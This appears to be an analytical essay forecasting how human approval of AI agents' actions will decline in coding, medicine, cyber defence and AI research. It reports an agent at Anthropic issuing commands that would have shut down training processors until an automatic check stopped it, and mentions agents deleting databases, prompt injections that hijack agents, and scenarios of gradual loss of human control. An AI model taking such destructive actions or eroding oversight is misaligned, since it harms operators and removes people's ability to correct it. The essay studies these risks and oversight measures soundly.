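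The evidence from cyber defence is less direct. Auto mode does some cyber defence itself by screening web pages and files for hidden instructions that could hijack the agent. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Nobody had to approve each block, and a wrong block usually causes only a delay. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.4%. But many were repeats, and real attackers can change their methods, much as bomb-makers can.

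Defenders also have less time to adopt new tools cautiously. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, points out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a slow-moving organisation to adopt AI. This supports the prediction that software will block routine attacks by itself, but we can infer much less from it about whether a hospital would let software disconnect its whole network.

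AI research fits the prediction best. According to Anthropic, agents at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, work overnight to improve test scores and deliver finished code for review in the morning. Nobody approves their individual steps while the staff are asleep. Most failed experiments waste only computing time, but some mistakes could do far more damage. At Anthropic, an agent issued commands that would have shut down hundreds of processors that were training AI models, but an automatic check stopped them.

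Companies' accounts of what AI agents did can understate how much people contributed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, note that the "single prompt" behind Google's demonstration was many thousands of lines long, and that Google didn't say clearly what counted as human intervention. They still count the demonstration as further evidence that agents can do certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

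People's remaining job in research may be to understand what the software has found. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes about mostly automated researchers producing results that people then have to make sense of, such as the proof of a conjecture in theoretical computer science. If people can't understand the results quickly enough, they may also lose control over what to study next, although the prediction in the table is only that they will stop approving individual experiments.

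### How software differs from a robot arm

The history of remote-controlled robots may make human control of AI look more durable than it is. Unlike a robot that has to touch an object to find out what it is, a coding agent can read the program it is changing, work on a copy and restore the original if something goes wrong. This removes much of the difficulty that has kept people in control of robots, except where the software's actions affect something outside the computer, such as a patient, that can't be restored from a backup.

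Copying software also costs almost nothing. If a function cost £20 million to develop and a million people used the coding agent, it would come to £20 per user. The same sum spread over Britain's T7s would come to about £164,000 per robot. A small market is therefore a much weaker reason to keep a person in control of a coding agent.

Evidence about software is also easier to collect. A company can run 30,000 tests of a coding agent side by side, while a small fleet of robots would take decades to do as many jobs. But as the sepsis tool showed, tests are useful only if they resemble the real work. Running more of them also doesn't help measure a kind of failure that the tests can't detect.

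Speed is probably the biggest difference. The surgical robot SRT-H was slower than a surgeon, which made it easier to watch. A coding agent is often much faster than its supervisor, so the person causes the delay. The formula for remote control with a delay, T = n(m + d + r), still applies if m is the time the agent needs for each of its n moves and d + r is the time it waits for each approval. An agent that makes 200 moves of 3 seconds each finishes in 10 minutes without approvals. If a person takes 30 seconds to notice and approve each move, the job takes 110 minutes.

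A better communication link can't remove this delay, so teleoperation is a poor guide to how long people will approve every step that software takes. It is more useful for predicting how people will control AI that operates physical machines, where contact, small fleets and slow testing still matter.

### Three forecasts

Researchers disagree about whether people will stay in charge after they stop approving each step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect they will. They argue that developers of high-stakes AI, such as self-driving cars, have to learn from real use, and that safety limits how fast they can do so. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that companies with poor control of their AI often lose out in the market. The robotaxi company Cruise, for example, was less cautious than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

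Narayanan and Kapoor think step-by-step human approval usually either becomes a formality or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer to monitor AI systems, restrict what the systems can access and design them to stop safely when something goes wrong. Their forecast excludes military AI, so it doesn't cover army bomb disposal.

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, not the most careful hospitals, will determine how fast AI spreads. It agrees that monitoring and restrictions are valuable, but expects them to work only while AI remains close to human ability.

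Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, respond with evidence from the profession where AI has advanced furthest. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents increased code written eightfold but software releases by only 30%. People still had to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. The essay compares the future engineer to a crane operator, which is slightly misleading because a crane operator steers continuously and an engineer with an agent doesn't.

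Some critics think paying people to stay in control will cost too much. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that law and shared norms can require human control, and that incidents of agents deleting databases make the news because they are unusual. But a quarter of Claude Code sessions started without permission checks, which suggests that loose supervision is common even if disasters are rare. Some of those users may still have reviewed the finished code.

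Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to competitors that don't, because AI can be faster and cheaper and can do more work than anyone can check. They think economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, and they expect people's influence to decline as that need does, even if no AI system ever rebels. People could try to use the state to protect their position, but companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence the state.

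Remote-controlled robots provide some indirect support for this argument. Armies don't compete for customers, so they don't lose any by having technicians steer robots by hand, and a nuclear site has no rival that might clean it up first. Operators in these fields have therefore had unusual protection from competition. Software companies have much less protection, so the survival of human control in bomb disposal is weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

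The best reply is in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026). The paper argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of control, but little that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the technology arrives. Employees of AI companies are a possible example. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them had signed a call for the US government to support ways of pacing automated AI development, according to a copy of the list from the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The petition shows only that people object, not that they can slow anything down.

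Survey evidence on jobs also doesn't clearly support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 21% of executives had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% because of AI they had introduced. They take this as evidence that AI isn't yet replacing workers. But the anticipatory cuts also resemble a process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which companies stop investing in people because they expect machines to take over.

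David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, makes a different forecast in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). He draws on work in the deep sea, aviation, war and space to argue that automation changes what people do and where they do it, but doesn't eliminate the need for them. For example, an engineer who writes a robot's software makes decisions in advance that a pilot would once have made on the spot. Experienced Claude Code users fit this pattern, since they approve fewer actions but interrupt more often.

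The weakness of Mindell's argument is that almost any outcome can count as a change in the form of human involvement. Even the loss of lift operators' jobs could count, because passengers still press the buttons and engineers still maintain the lifts. Mindell's examples also involve expensive machines with expert crews, whose time costs little compared with the mission. A company with thousands of software agents may not want to pay people to supervise them that closely.

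In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor and their main opponents in the argument about speed agree that in 2029 AI may still be unfit for uses that demand very high reliability. They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. But they expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and that already looks wrong, because mostly automated researchers are producing new results.

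### When control is only nominal

The four conditions allow a dangerous combination, in which a person can't keep pace and nobody can undo a mistake. Competition may then push people out of the individual steps while law or custom keeps them officially responsible. This is nominal control, in which a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, information or skill to change the outcome. Such a person can easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they could not have prevented.

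The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better machines can make human control less effective. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to an operator, who then has to handle the hardest situations with little practice. They also install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. A person who can't make those decisions as well or as quickly will catch only obvious errors.

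In Anthropic's experiment, people paid less attention as the work went on. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code users seem to exercise more control when asked to approve a whole plan. They reject 39% of plans, but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. A rejection may not be a good decision, but it suggests that the user read the plan. A surgeon who approves a plan for milling bone is in a similar position.

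Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets credit, so that people can effectively oversee them in use, according to INNOQ's *Article 14*. The text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, detect problems and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to reject or reverse the system's output and stop it safely, as activeMind.legal sets out.

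The article generally doesn't require a person to approve every action. The main exception is biometric identification, such as face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, although *EU AI Act human oversight* notes exceptions for some police and border work. Ordinary coding agents aren't on the high-risk list, so the article doesn't prevent companies from dropping approvals for them.

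None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for hiring, credit and other stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed that date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products, they take effect on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices among these products.

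Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to overcome it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that people trust accurate systems more and so become worse at noticing their failures, and that Article 14 doesn't seriously address this problem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for the problem between companies that build AI systems and organisations that use them. A company can build a stop button into a system, but the hospital using it decides how many cases a doctor has to review in an hour.

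A direct way to test for nominal control is to plant mistakes and count how many the overseer catches. If an overseer catches 29 out of 29, we can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of similar mistakes. British engineers used the same calculation for software that inspects welds. The testers who approved dangerous commands would have failed this test almost immediately.

### What would count against the predictions by 2030

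The predictions are useful only if they could turn out to be wrong, so the table lists what should be true at the end of 2030 if the four conditions are right, and what would count against them.

| Work | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | People approve plans and risky changes, but few other steps | Most professionals approve ordinary actions one by one, or routinely let agents delete live data without approval |
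| Medicine | A clinician approves nearly every treatment decision, or a plan that covers it | Large hospitals let software choose treatments for serious illnesses without either |
| Cyber defence | Software blocks routine attacks by itself, while people decide on major shutdowns | Organisations whose staff approve each block suffer no more successful attacks than others |
| AI research | Software runs most experiments without approval for each one, while people decide on releases | Leading companies approve every experiment and still keep up with rivals, or let software decide on releases |

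A signature alone wouldn't confirm the predictions about medicine or releases. If clinicians approved every treatment but caught few of the mistakes planted to test them, their control would be only nominal. That result would also count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to remain able to intervene when it matters.

Kulveit and colleagues' forecast would look weaker if companies with careful human review kept their market share against companies without it. Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted a stricter test. In the statement Asterisk published, they agree that their view will have failed if, within a decade, companies build and deploy AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Mindell's forecast is the hardest to test, but it would be in doubt if important work went on without anyone who set its goals, reviewed its results or could stop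 it.
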